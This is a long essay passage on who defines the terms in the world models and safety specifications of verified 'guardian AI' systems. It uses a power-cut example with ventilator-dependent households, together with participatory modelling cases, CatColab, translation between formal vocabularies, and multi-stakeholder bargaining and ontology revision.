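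The residents of Pickering were interested in holding water back in the hills above the town. Models built to design flood walls in the town were poorly suited to showing the combined effect of many small barriers upstream, so the scientists wrote a new, simpler model. A user could place low barriers, called *bunds*, along the streams above Pickering and see how much they reduced the flood peak in the town. In the terms used for guardian AIs, the residents had changed what the world model could describe, and therefore which measures anyone could compare.

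Landström, Whatmore and colleagues (2011), in *Coproducing flood risk knowledge*, say that the group's proposals reached people who had not been at the meetings through the model. The model had a practical advantage over a petition because officials could run it and dispute the results.

A partnership of public bodies then set up a scheme called Slowing the Flow, which built well over 100 dams of timber and branches, planted woodland, and in 2015 finished an upstream bund that can hold about 120,000 cubic metres of water. The partnership estimated that these measures would cut the town's yearly chance of flooding from 25 per cent to 4 per cent or less. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one flood in ten years falls from about 94 per cent (1 − 0.75¹⁰) to about 34 per cent (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

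The group can't take all the credit, because foresters were already interested in slowing rivers with woodland, and engineers designed the large bund, which differs from the many small ones in the group's model. Much of the evidence about the group also comes from its own members. Landström and colleagues draw on the team's social scientists, who studied the modellers, and on the modellers' accounts and the team's reflections.

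Ryedale was also an easier case than most guardian AIs would be. Nearly everyone in Pickering wanted less flooding, whereas the north and the south in the power-cut example each want the other to take the cuts. Even in Ryedale, storing water upstream means flooding somebody's land, and a group of only townspeople might not have had much to say about that. But the case shows that people without training in hydrology can change the structure of a model as well as its settings. They had a modeller willing to write new code, and no other system yet depended on the old model.

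### From complaints to a specification

A team that wanted to do the same for the power-cut planner could work in five steps.

The process would start by collecting harms in people's own words. Interviewers should ask about incidents, because "What happened in your house the last time the power went off?" gets more usable answers than "What do you value?". They should write down what people say and avoid showing them the engineers' diagrams. The organisers have to choose whom to ask, and the people with the most to lose may be the hardest to reach, since somebody on a ventilator is unlikely to come to an evening meeting.

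The interviewers also have to decide when to stop, and a rule of thumb from I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help. The chance that the next report describes a new kind of harm is roughly the number of kinds reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports. If 12 kinds of harm have come up once each in 200 reports, the chance is about 6 per cent. The estimate applies only to reports from people like those already interviewed. If the notes mention megawatts throughout, or every harm fits a column that was already in the operator's database, the interviewers have probably been collecting the engineers' concepts.

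In the second step, a small team, including some of the interviewees, drafts candidate concepts. The team gives each concept a definition in ordinary words, a few clear examples, a borderline case and a note on how to measure it. The main choice is how broad to make each concept. "Household with a ventilator" is easy to check but misses households that keep insulin in a fridge. "Household where a power cut endangers somebody's health" covers both, but applying it requires medical judgement.

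Dobbe and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes at this stage. Designers can leave out a feature that people would have wanted to argue about, or include one in a form that shuts out some objections. A medical register would be an example of the second. It would make most of the 20 households visible to the guardian AI, but a family that doesn't want the grid operator to know about an illness wouldn't sign up, so the rule wouldn't protect them. A good check is to show the draft to the woman whose story prompted it and ask whether she recognises her complaint.

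Third, the team runs the paired-situations test on each concept. Some of the pairs should come from people who dislike the concept, because its authors will tend to think of pairs it handles well. If every pair passes at the first attempt, the pairs were probably too easy. Sometimes the concept separates a pair but people disagree about which situation is worse. Redrafting can't fix that, so the team should record the disagreement and send it to somebody with the authority to decide, instead of picking a side by adjusting the definition.

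The fourth step is to choose the formal language. By now the team knows whether people want limits on single events, guarantees that an option stays open, or comparisons between similar households, and these need different logics. An engineer could fairly object that choosing this late risks months of work on concepts that no verifier can handle. To reduce that risk, a verification engineer can attend the meetings from the second step on and estimate how hard each concept would be to check, but she should not have the power to veto any. If the operator signed a contract for a particular tool before the first interview, the team has no real choice to make at this step.

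Finally, the team publishes every concern it dropped, in the original words, with the reason, the name of whoever made the decision and what would reopen it. If people reported 60 kinds of harm and the specification covers 38, the list has to include the other 22. Some reasons will be good, such as that measuring the harm would require a microphone in people's homes. But marking most entries "out of scope" doesn't explain why the team dropped them.

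### Three AI projects that asked the public

Several AI projects have carried out parts of this procedure. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues described in 2019, helped 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, decide which organisations should receive donated food. Collective Constitutional AI, by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues (2024), used public input to write principles for training one of Anthropic's language models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a public survey about its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec.

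| Project | Who took part | What they started from | How researchers converted the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff | A short list of features, such as travel time, the poverty rate and the time since the last donation | Participants compared possible recipients or wrote scoring rules; software built a model of each person's views, and the models voted |
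| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | 21 seed statements, to which people could add their own | Researchers screened and merged statements with broad support, then rewrote them as instructions for training |
| OpenAI's survey | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Prompts and possible answers that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI compared people's rankings with a model's reading of the Model Spec, drafted changes where they differed, and decided which to adopt |

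WeBuildAI gave participants the most direct influence over decisions. Each person's model ranked all the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives a recipient more points the higher it comes in each ranking. But the models could use only the listed features. The researchers had talked to stakeholders when they drew up the list, but a volunteer who cared about something that wasn't on it, such as whether a recipient had a working fridge, could not have shown this when comparing pairs of recipients.

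Collective Constitutional AI was the most open to new concepts. Participants submitted 1,127 statements of their own. One principle in the resulting public constitution is that the model should be accessible to people with disabilities. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. The trained model showed less bias than a comparison model across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and math tests.

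Rare concerns fare worse when concepts are selected by broad support. People cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 for each submitted statement. The 20 households with medical equipment are 1 per cent of the region. If the same share of voters had depended on such equipment, a statement about it would have received an average of 34 × 0.01, or about 0.34, votes from them. Many other people would sympathise, but a concept shouldn't need broad support to get into the vocabulary, because including it doesn't commit anyone to a rule. People could vote later, when they decide what the rule should be.

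In OpenAI's survey, participants mostly reacted to cases the company had supplied, though they could explain their rankings in their own words. OpenAI kept the final decision, but it published which proposals it had adopted, deferred or declined, with reasons. Of the three projects, this record is the closest to a list of dropped concerns, although it starts from the proposals OpenAI drafted rather than everything participants said.

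Two of the three projects produced rules in English, so nobody's concern could be left out for lack of a formal term. But a guardian AI that checks proofs needs rules written in logic, so somebody or something has to translate the English.

### Asking a language model to translate

Dalrymple expects AI assistants to help people draft specifications, and an obvious job for them is translation. A resident would describe what she wants, a language model would write it as a formula over the world model, and the verifier would check plans against the formula. If this worked, the team could try out hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

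Evidence on translation accuracy is discouraging but limited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the 2026 survey, reports that on one benchmark between 24.8 and 34.2 per cent of translations from English into PDDL, a planning language, preserved the meaning. The survey covers work from 2022 onwards, so that figure may come from older models, and newer ones may do much better. It also gives most of its main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies.

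Its more troubling observation is that translations tend to have correct syntax even when the meaning is wrong. The verifier will reject a formula with a missing bracket, which alerts people to the mistake, but it will accept a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. If errors were independent, even 95 per cent accuracy would give a panel with 30 rules only a 0.95³⁰, or roughly 21 per cent, chance of getting all of them translated correctly.

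Better translators would reduce those errors, but they wouldn't supply missing terms. Suppose the world model records only *n* and *s*, and a nurse writes, "Don't leave anyone on a ventilator without power for more than an hour." A translator that insists on producing a formula might do one of two things. It could pick the nearest available term and return

G(*s* ≤ 0.1)

which limits cuts in the south to 0.1 megawatts. This looks protective, but 0.1 megawatts is 100 households, enough to include all 20 that depend on medical equipment. Or it could make up a term and return

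G(¬ventilator_off)

meaning that no ventilator is ever off. If the software treats an undefined term as false, every plan satisfies this rule, and the verifier will report that the ventilators are safe.

In both cases the nurse sees her request marked as complete. The loss is harder to spot than an outright refusal, because a rule now has her name next to it.

The simplest safeguard is to let the translator reject words for which the world model has no term and return a list of them to the people drafting concepts. A second program can also translate each formula back into plain English without seeing the original. The nurse would then read "the south never loses more than 0.1 megawatts" and notice that it no longer mentions her patients. The team can also run the formula on plans A and B. If it can't distinguish between them, it doesn't express her wish, even if the English version sounds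 right.

With these safeguards, translation could be very useful early on, when new concepts are still easy to add. Designers could look through a hundred failed translations and see which concepts people keep asking for.

### Who should define the harms?

A procedure for proposing concepts leaves open who decides when people disagree about them. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee say that decisions about which risks society should accept must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research and academic institutions informing them. The first of the ten gaps they find in the UK's arrangements is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

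*House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the MPs' report, describes a fairly clear division of labour. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Companies, the public and Parliament would be entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and "with what right of challenge".

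This would be much better than the current situation, in which companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A minister could also protect the 20 households even if the other 1,980 would rather not pay for it.

A right to challenge a limit is different from a right to propose a concept, though. A separate parliamentary committee, on human rights, came closer to giving the public a say over concepts. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wanted some uses of AI banned and the public consulted on the details of what the ban covers. Whether this would help depends on whether people could suggest uses to ban or only comment on a finished list.

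The same problem could arise between ministers and their own experts. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham says that elected governments must shape the future of AI, and that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. If the institute's staff choose the terms, governments will find it much easier to argue about the numbers in the draft standards than about terms the draft leaves out.

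## Using several vocabularies at once

Nurses, ministers and grid engineers may never agree on one set of terms, and perhaps they don't have to. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes accepting "differing models and specifications from all stakeholders" and then searching for a bargain between them. District nurses could contribute a world model that includes households and ventilators, the grid operator could keep one that uses megawatts, and they wouldn't have to settle whose vocabulary is right.

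Somebody would still have to store both models in one system, connect them, and get a single decision out of them. ARIA's planned meta-ontology is meant to store and connect them. Ammann wants it because real systems combine parts that belong to different modelling traditions. A power grid has switches that are open or closed and voltages that vary continuously, and it is affected by weather that nobody can forecast exactly. Engineers use different mathematics for each.

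### How CatColab joins models

ARIA is relying on category theory, based on the idea that almost any model can be drawn as a diagram of things and arrows that obeys stated rules. A modelling language is then a list of the permitted things, arrows and rules. Since all modelling languages share this form, programmers can write the software for joining or comparing diagrams once and use it for every language.

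CatColab is the working example. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute with staff in Oxford and Berkeley, develops it with support from ARIA. *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version. A user picks a *logic*, CatColab's word for a modelling language, and builds a model in it. Biologists use one logic to show which molecules switch genes on and off. Policy analysts use another to trace the effects of policies such as a carbon credit scheme. The two logics turned out to be mathematically identical, so the programmers wrote the core code once and gave it two front ends.

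One of the simplest logics is the *olog*, or ontology log, which David Spivak and Robert Kent introduced in 2011. An olog has boxes for kinds of things and arrows for relationships, and each arrow must match every item in one box to exactly one item in another. An arrow can go from household to street, because each household is on one street, but not from household to resident, because several people may live in a household. The modeller has to draw that arrow from resident to household instead.

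Users can also build large models out of small ones. In an example from Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), a user draws a predator-prey model, uses it once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, then declares that the rabbits in both are the same. In January 2026 this worked only for some logics. By June, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), it worked for all of them, and users could also build and simulate their own systems of simple differential equations. The software changes quickly, with 96 merged sets of changes in 97 days according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026).

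The nurses and the operator could join their models in this way if both contained "household without power". If the operator's model has only *n* and *s*, the two models share no variable, and somebody has to write a third that relates megawatts to households. CatColab can check that this third model is well formed, but not that it matches households to the correct switch.

Translation from one logic to another is further off. Topos promised it "soon" in 2024, but Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the project's main page, still listed it as a future feature in June 2026. Topos also doesn't claim that the translations will be faithful. Its example starts from a diagram of stocks, flows between them, and links that show which stocks affect which flows. The software discards the links to turn this into a simpler diagram of causes and effects. The two standard ways to go back are to link every stock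 to every flow or to add no links. Most real systems have only some of these links, so neither option would restore their original diagrams.

### A translation that loses the batteries

In the 1980s Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall worked out what a correct translation between formal vocabularies has to do. They used the term *institution* for a logic described abstractly enough to compare with others. An institution consists of vocabularies, the sentences people can write in each, the models that make those sentences true or false, and one condition relating these parts.

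Let σ be a translation from a small vocabulary to a larger one. Take any sentence φ in the small vocabulary and any model M for the larger one. The condition is

M satisfies σ(φ) if and only if M, restricted to the small vocabulary, satisfies φ

In other words, it makes no difference whether you translate the sentence or simplify the model. You get the same answer.

Suppose 6 of the 20 medically dependent households have a ventilator with no battery, and the other 14 have one with a four-hour battery. The nurses' olog has an arrow from household to device and another from device to battery life. The operator's model records only whether a household is a "priority customer", and all 20 are. The translation σ turns "priority customer" into "medically dependent household", so the operator's rule "no priority customer loses power" becomes "no medically dependent household loses power". The condition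 holds because every evening satisfies both rules or neither. The nurses can therefore trust any rule the operator sends them.

Goguen and Burstall's condition guarantees nothing about translation in the other direction. For example, the rule "No household with a batteryless ventilator loses power" cannot be stated in the operator's vocabulary, and the closest rule that can be stated there covers all 20 households.

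Losing this distinction can reverse a decision. During a severe shortage, plan F disconnects ten of the households with batteries for an hour, and plan G disconnects the six without batteries. To the nurses, F is harmless and G could kill people. In the operator's model, F cuts off ten priority customers and G cuts off six, so a rule that minimises the number of priority customers without power selects G.

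A tester can detect this kind of loss by translating a term there and back. For example, "household with a batteryless ventilator" becomes "priority customer", which comes back as "medically dependent household". A translation *t* loses nothing only if some return translation *r* gives *r*(*t*(*x*)) = *x* for every term *x*. If *t* gives two terms the same translation, no *r* can recover both. A list of 300 kinds of device has 44,850 pairs, which a program can check in well under a second, so there is little excuse for not publishing the pairs that share a translation.

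Dropping a term isn't always a loss. *Changing the frame* (2026), an essay by CatColab's developers, works through American airline records in which each flight belongs to one direction of a journey, and each direction belongs to a ticket. The flight records also name the ticket directly. Because the direction already identifies the ticket, a modeller can delete that column and recompute it when needed, whereas the operator can't recompute battery life from a tick.

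Sometimes no faithful translation exists. LTL, which describes single runs, cannot express the rule that supply can always be restored, so a translator from CTL has to refuse the rule or approximate it. Users need to know which it did.

### Bargaining when people expect different things

Under Dalrymple's proposal, each group would value the plans using its own world model, and a solver would look for a Nash bargaining solution. Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues set out a roadmap for a small working version. By then, Dalrymple had written code for two parties.

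In the simplest version, experts or policymakers describe the available options, so the groups could apply their own values but have no say over which options are listed. The software then asks each stakeholder which features of the decision she cares about and proposes a numerical measure for each. For fairness, it might propose the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This approach is quick and easy to use, but a resident who meant "tell us in advance" by fairness would have to notice that the Gini coefficient measures something else.

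Bargaining suits disagreements about values much better than disagreements about facts. Suppose the groups agree that the north takes all the cuts on windy evenings and the south takes them on calm ones. The north's model puts the chance of wind at 10 per cent, and the south's puts it at 90 per cent. Each group expects to lose power on one evening in ten, so both accept the deal. But one district or the other loses power every evening, so at least one group is badly mistaken. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. The groups should compare forecasts before they bargain, which they can do only if somebody has translated "windy" the same way for both.

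A commenter on Dalrymple's list raised a different problem, about the starting point. Dalrymple measures each person's gain against a *random dictator*, meaning what that person could expect if one stakeholder, picked by lot, decided everything. The commenter objects that a few fanatics could dominate the result. For example, suppose 1,000 people score ordinary outcomes from 0 to 10, and one of them, as dictator, would impose something the others score at −1,000,000. His 1-in-1,000 chance lowers everyone else's starting point by about 1,000, so a deal worth −900 to them counts as an improvement. People's preferences about power cuts are not that extreme, and designers could limit what the imaginary dictator may do. Those limits would matter a great deal for a guardian AI with wide powers.

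### The common core and the worst case

Bargaining selects a plan but doesn't show that the plan is safe. If the models' assessments of the danger differ, the guardian AI needs a rule for combining them.

Suppose the limit is a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. A plan's risk is 0.5 per cent in the nurses' model and 0.8 per cent in the operator's, so the plan passes. Then a third group submits a model in which the risk is 3 per cent.

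One rule is to act only on the *common core*, the part on which all the models agree. The models don't all put the plan above the limit, so it still passes. This rule is attractive because a proof that uses only shared assumptions is valid in every group's model, and each group can check it in its own terms. But a new model can only shrink the core. If the operator's model contains only *n* and *s*, the core contains nothing about ventilators, however good the nurses' model is. Any group can therefore keep a subject out by submitting a crude model that omits it.

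The opposite rule is to take the *worst case* over all the models. The highest figure is now 3 per cent, so the guardian AI blocks the plan. This rule fits the mathematics of guaranteed safe AI well, since a world model there may already return a set of probability distributions, and adding another model just makes the set larger once somebody has translated all the models into the same states. The rule also protects minorities, because the nurses' model would be enough to stop plan G even if nobody else had considered batteries.

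However, the maximum of a list never falls when the list gets longer, so adding a model can block a plan that would have passed but can't unblock one. Anyone allowed to add a model therefore has a veto. A northern councillor who dislikes a plan can now sponsor a pessimistic model instead of keeping a term out of the vocabulary.

Honest mistakes have the same effect. If 20 groups each submit a model that wrongly puts 5 per cent of safe plans over the limit, and the errors are independent, the guardian AI will block 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of safe plans. As with any absolute limit, the automatic switches that take over when a plan is blocked may be far more dangerous than the plan. It would be better to run every model on the switches too, and permit a plan that is at least as safe as the switches according to every model.

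Averaging is a less strict alternative. If the third model has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the average risk is 0.65(1 − *w*) + 3*w* per cent, which exceeds 1 per cent when *w* is more than about 0.15. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the result. Weighting by population would give the 20 households 1 per cent of the total weight, and their model would almost never affect the result.

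Admission tests could keep out bad models without silencing small groups. If a plan really carried a 3 per cent risk of harm each evening, the chance of 100 evenings without harm would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Two years without harm, at 50 evenings a year, would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the pessimistic model. But the guardian AI has blocked the plan, so the evidence has to come from other regions or similar plans, and there will never be enough of it to test a claimed one-in-a-million risk of disaster.

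The rules work better together. The guardian AI could apply the worst-case rule to a short list of grave harms, and every group would be entitled to use its own terms. The groups would then bargain over the remaining plans. Somebody would still have to draw up the list and run the admission tests.

### Does the power just move up a level?

One objection is that when groups bring their own models, the grid engineer's power only moves to the people who design the meta-ontology or translate between the models.

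CatColab shows that such a level exists. Its logics are built on what its developers call *doctrines*, which determine what a logic can contain, such as whether an arrow may have several inputs. A nurse would want several inputs because how long a patient can safely go without power may depend on both the device and the room temperature. In 2024 Topos described arrows with several inputs as the next big step, and didn't expect to let users see the doctrines any time soon. It has since added Petri nets, a notation in which one process can have many inputs. It also planned a "logic for logics" to let users define their own languages, but someone would have to write the rules of that logic too.

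CatColab's developers argue in *Changing the frame* that category theory can describe many kinds of modelling without privileging any of them. That is fair as a claim about mathematics, but category theory does privilege people who know it. Topos began CatColab because its earlier tools required so much category theory that few others used them.

Even so, power over the meta-ontology is hard to aim at a particular group. The engineer who chose *n* and *s* shut out 20 particular households, but a mathematician who leaves out arrows with several inputs hinders epidemiologists, engineers and nurses alike. She can't use the omission to help the north against the south, and she will hear complaints from all sides. She also has competitors. Rabe (2013), in *A logical framework combining model and proof theory*, describes how logicians developed frameworks to relate the growing number of logics,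 and how research on those frameworks then diverged too. If one framework can't express a concept, another may, provided the guardian AI accepts proofs from both.

Translators are a more serious worry. Translating "batteryless ventilator" as "priority customer" was as specific a decision as recording megawatts, and it is harder to spot because the nurses and the operator may each read only their own side of the translation. The regress objection is therefore strong against the translations, though fairly weak against the meta-ontology. The group whose terms are being translated should run the there-and-back test and have the right to reject the result.

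The framework's designers are at least easy to find, because Topos now publishes its design proposals with a date and an author, and invites outsiders to discuss them. One proposal for CatColab, *Splitting logics into builder syntax and interpretation*, suggests separating what users build on the screen from how the core software interprets it. A nurse could review what users build, but she would need a mathematician to tell her whether the software's interpretation kept her meaning. If she found a fault in the foundations, there might be nobody who still had funding to fix it. Topos wrote in January 2026 that CatColab had only just reached the stage for "serious conversations" with experts from other disciplines about what they need. By late September, ARIA had marked at least seven of its theory projects as closed, including one called "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI".

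### What the nurses would still need

With a general framework, the nurses no longer need the engineer's permission to write "ventilator without a battery". This removes the excuse that the notation can't express their concern, but someone still has to build a model that a verifier can use.

*Why build a categorical model?* (Hosgood, 2026) describes rebuilding a published model of how the immune system responds to a respiratory virus. The original had six equations, a table of parameters and an informal diagram. In the model, infected cells die, produce virus and trigger a defensive protein called interferon. The equations are the same whether these count as one process, two or three, so Hosgood had to decide what the original modellers meant. He also lists his mistakes, which included arrows pointing the wrong way, missing terms, and a box called "inteferon" beside one called "interferon".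 Two parts of his final diagram still carry warning signs.

Hosgood, a mathematician who works on CatColab, offers the exercise partly as an argument for software that catches such slips. But if six equations take an expert this much care, a group of nurses will need to hire a modeller. Checking a model takes less training than building one. Hosgood wanted to give people something they could point at and say "this sounds wrong", and a nurse could do that with a diagram of her own patients.

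Data may be the hardest part. CatColab distinguishes a model, which lists kinds of things, from an *instance*, which lists the actual things. The nurses could draw household → device → battery life in a few minutes, but filling it in would take a row for each of 2,000 households. The operator has the addresses, and the hospital has the list of devices. Ammann wants research on proofs that outsiders can check without seeing the private information behind them. With such a proof, the hospital could certify that a plan cuts off nobody who lacks a battery, without the operator learning who is ill.

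### The Gaia Network

The Gaia Network, a design published in 2023 as a more practical route to Dalrymple's architecture, would spread the modelling among many parties from the start. Anyone could host a model of the part of the world they know best, such as a farm or a river. Rival models of the same thing could coexist, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them. The designers wanted built-in payments for models that reduce other people's uncertainty, which might cover the cost of building them.

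They built a demonstration in 2023 for land projects in Colombia. Each plot had its own model, which combined satellite data with reports from the people working the land and passed what it learned to the models for neighbouring plots. GPT-4 helped turn the knowledge of scientists and field workers into code, so contributors didn't all have to be programmers. The demonstration lacked some important parts of the full design, and the team had no funding to turn it into a product.

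Payment for better predictions is only a limited help to the 20 households. A model of ventilators and batteries does almost nothing to improve a forecast of electricity demand, so it would earn little unless a hospital or an insurer wanted it. Free choice among models doesn't help much either, since the operator could keep using its own. The Gaia Network is deliberately less formal than ARIA's design, which makes it easier to join but would leave a guardian AI that requires proofs with less to check.

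Its designers expect errors to disappear as evidence accumulates, which is plausible for wrong numbers. But they acknowledge that a model with too simple a structure can leave its user with assumptions that no later evidence will change. For example, an operator whose model doesn't represent ventilators could collect meter readings for ten years without learning that anyone had one.

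## Changing the vocabulary once a guardian AI is running

A vocabulary that satisfied everybody at first would still go out of date. When a telephone company replaces its copper lines with broadband, a household that loses power may also lose its only way to call an ambulance. A world model built before the switch would have no term for this harm, because it didn't exist yet.

New science has the same effect. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's list of diagnoses and causes of death. Countries have revised it about every ten years since 1900 to keep up with medicine, except for a 20-year gap before the tenth revision, according to *International Classification of Diseases (ICD)*, a page from the CDC, the American public health agency.

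Sometimes people find that a term misdescribes them. For the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), WHO proposed to replace the little-used diagnosis "senility" with "old age". Many organisations for older people objected, as did Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, who describe the dispute in *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* (2022). They feared that doctors would apply the code to anyone above a certain age and overlook treatable conditions. After campaigns in several countries, they met WHO's committee in October 2021 and submitted three alternatives through its official platform. WHO changed the term to "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity". WHO had never meant to call age a disease, so the influence of its first wording was unintended.

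### Carrying values into a new ontology

Once designers change the terms, somebody has to decide what the old requirements now mean. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for an AI system that replaces its own model of the world. The system's goal is a utility function U, which scores each state in the old ontology O₀. If the system adopts a better ontology O₁, U does not score any of the new states. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

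His solution is a function φ that translates each new state into old terms. The score of a new state x is then

U(φ(x))

The translation can be uncertain. If φ maps x to each of two old states with probability 0.5, x gets the average of their scores.

To find φ, de Blanc ignores the names of the states and compares how the two models behave. He also needs a second function that translates old states into new ones. He can then predict the result of an action directly in the new model, or translate the starting state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. Good translations make these two predictions nearly agree, in both directions, and make the models' predictions of what the system's sensors will show agree too. A program searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total disagreement.

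He tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. The best result from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. The robot therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the system's sensors and possible actions stay the same. For a safety specification, there is a more basic limit. Every new score is an average of old scores, so no new state can score worse than the worst state in the old ontology. And, as with any abstraction map, two new states that φ translates into the same old state get the same score. A distinction that stakeholders spent two years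 getting into the model would make no difference until a person gave the two sides different values.

### Splitting "household" in two

In this example, the rule "no household is without power for more than four hours" limits a household's total time without power in one evening. The designers now split "household" into two categories, the 20 households that depend on medical equipment and the other 1,980. As before, 14 of the 20 have a four-hour battery and six have none.

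One default is to keep the four-hour limit for both groups. This happens automatically if the translation maps both kinds of household back to "household." The guardian AI permits the same plans as before, so the limit barely covers the 14 households with batteries and doesn't cover the six without. The operator gains because it doesn't have to change anything, while the families on ventilators have to start a new campaign before the term is of any use to them.

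Another default is to tighten the limit for the dependent households, for example to one hour. If an evening's shortage comes to three hours for each of the 2,000 households, the 20 dependent ones would lose power for one hour each, and the other 1,980 would absorb the remaining 40 household-hours, or about 1.2 extra minutes each. Protecting the 20 completely would raise that to 1.8 minutes. If 200 households registered as dependent and lost one hour each, the other 1,800 would lose an extra 13 minutes each, so the operator would have a fair reason to check the register. A family that hasn't registered gains nothing from the split and loses power for slightly longer than before.

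The designers could also suspend the rule until stakeholders decide, but the guardian AI would still have to approve or block each evening's plan. With 50 evenings of shortage a year, a 60-day suspension would cover about eight of them. If the guardian AI treats the suspended rule as no rule, the operator can leave a ventilator without power all night. If it blocks every plan the rule would have covered, the automatic switches disconnect whole streets. A suspension therefore needs an interim limit, and anyone who prefers that limit has a reason to delay the decision.

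| Default | Who gains | Who has to push for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep four hours for both | The operator | Dependent households |
| Tighten the limit for dependent households | Registered dependent households | The operator, or anyone who finds the extra minutes unfair |
| Suspend, with no interim limit | The operator | Dependent households |
| Suspend, and block all affected plans | Nobody, since the switches take over | Everybody |
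| Suspend, with a strict interim limit and a deadline | Dependent households until the deadline | The operator |

In this example the last row is the best choice, because tightening the limit by mistake would take a minute or two of most people's time, while waiting by mistake could kill somebody. Other splits are harder. If the designers divided "building" into homes and shops, neither side would suffer irreversible harm, and it would be reasonable to keep the old limit until people had talked.

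### Replaying the old requirements

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture included preference software that would reapply each old moral requirement whenever somebody added a concept to the world model. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* compares this to "rebase", a command in Git, a program for tracking changes to files. A programmer who has been working from an old version of a file can use rebase to replay her changes, one at a time, on top of the newest version. When a change no longer fits, Git stops so that she can fix it.

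This could go wrong with the household rule. If the new model keeps the term "household" and places the two kinds under it, the old rule still fits. A simple replay would find no conflict, the four-hour limit would stay in place for both groups, and no one would be asked. If the designers had deleted "household" and left only the two new terms, the replay would stop. So the decision to keep or delete the parent term, which looks like tidying, determines whether stakeholders hear about the split.

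A better replay would check for changes in meaning. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to merge changes as structured objects instead of lines of text, and to identify the constraint that a conflicting change violates. Designers could add a constraint that any requirement mentioning a split term needs new approval from the people the split describes. The merge would then stop at the household rule and show the reason. Getting these approvals would take time, since a common word may appear in hundreds of requirements. Reviewers could handle many of them in batches, but a reviewer with 300 requirements to approve and a short deadline is likely to accept the default.

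### Ways to object after deployment

Replaying requirements helps only after somebody has noticed that a term is missing. Once a guardian AI is running, there are at least five ways to notice this, and each has a different weakness.

Residents, nurses and control-room staff need a reporting channel where they can describe a harm in their own words, without picking a category. A reader then checks whether the world model has terms for that harm. Running the channel mostly takes the reader's time. It works badly if people don't know that a guardian AI approved the plan that hurt them, and those who are ill or frightened may not write in. It can also fail if a clerk files "Dad's ventilator stopped" under "complaints about duration", because that translates the report into the vocabulary it was meant to challenge. Whoever runs the channel should therefore keep the original text. Geoffrey Bowker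 and Susan Leigh Star report in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) that officials used to destroy the records of the negotiations behind each new edition of the ICD, so later readers often couldn't find out what people had argued about.

A **residual category** holds cases that fit nowhere else. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, gives everyday examples from surveys, such as "none of the above" and "not applicable". For a guardian AI, a case in this category would go to a person for a decision instead of being forced into the nearest term. A control-room official might put a plan there because the only bridge to the hospital is closed that evening and the model does not include bridges.

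The history of the ICD shows how such a box gets overused. Around 1900, Berlin's doctors were reluctant to give details of their patients' illnesses. One table listed 1,571 cases of acute bronchitis, 225 of chronic bronchitis and 12,844 recorded only as "bronchitis". Jacques Bertillon, the French statistician who led the early revisions, estimated that the residual categories for Paris in 1900 together accounted for more than half of all deaths. The committee spread the vague cases over many headings. American delegates wanted to drop "children's convulsions" as ill-defined, but the committee kept it because dropping it would have produced so many "unknown causes" that people would have stopped trusting the statistics.

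Spreading them out also made it harder to see how much the classification was missing. A guardian AI's operator would be tempted to do the same, so it should publish one total. It should also separate "other", where people know what happened but have no term for it, from "unknown", where nobody has found out, because a large number of "other" cases calls for new terms and a large number of "unknown" cases calls for better data.

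However, the box works much better for power cuts than for software, where people can't read everything in it. If a guardian AI checks 1,000 software actions a minute and refers one in 1,000, its reviewers receive 1,440 cases a day and will soon approve most of them without much thought.

**Monitors.** Ammann proposes software that checks, while a system runs, whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. Such a monitor works without anyone complaining, but to catch plan B it would need data from outside the model, such as ambulance calls. Detection is slow when the harm is rare. If shortages normally bring four ambulance calls an evening, and bad plans add one on average, the monitor would need about 25 evenings of shortage, or half a year, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. A more sensitive setting produces false alarms. With 2,000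 household meters read every hour and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the control room would get 48 false alarms a day.

With **expiry dates**, each term or requirement lapses unless somebody renews it. The Open Agency Architecture used time limits for AI policies, such as a week for a high-level one, so that people could start again if they disliked the results. Vocabularies need longer limits, because even if 300 terms each last three years, the reviewers have about two to consider every week. A protection could disappear because nobody got round to renewing it, or because its opponents blocked renewal by staying away from the meeting. It is safer for expiry to require a vote while the old rule stays in force. But then the reviewers can put off the vote, so the operator needs to lose something as the delay goes on, such as permission to run new kinds of plan.

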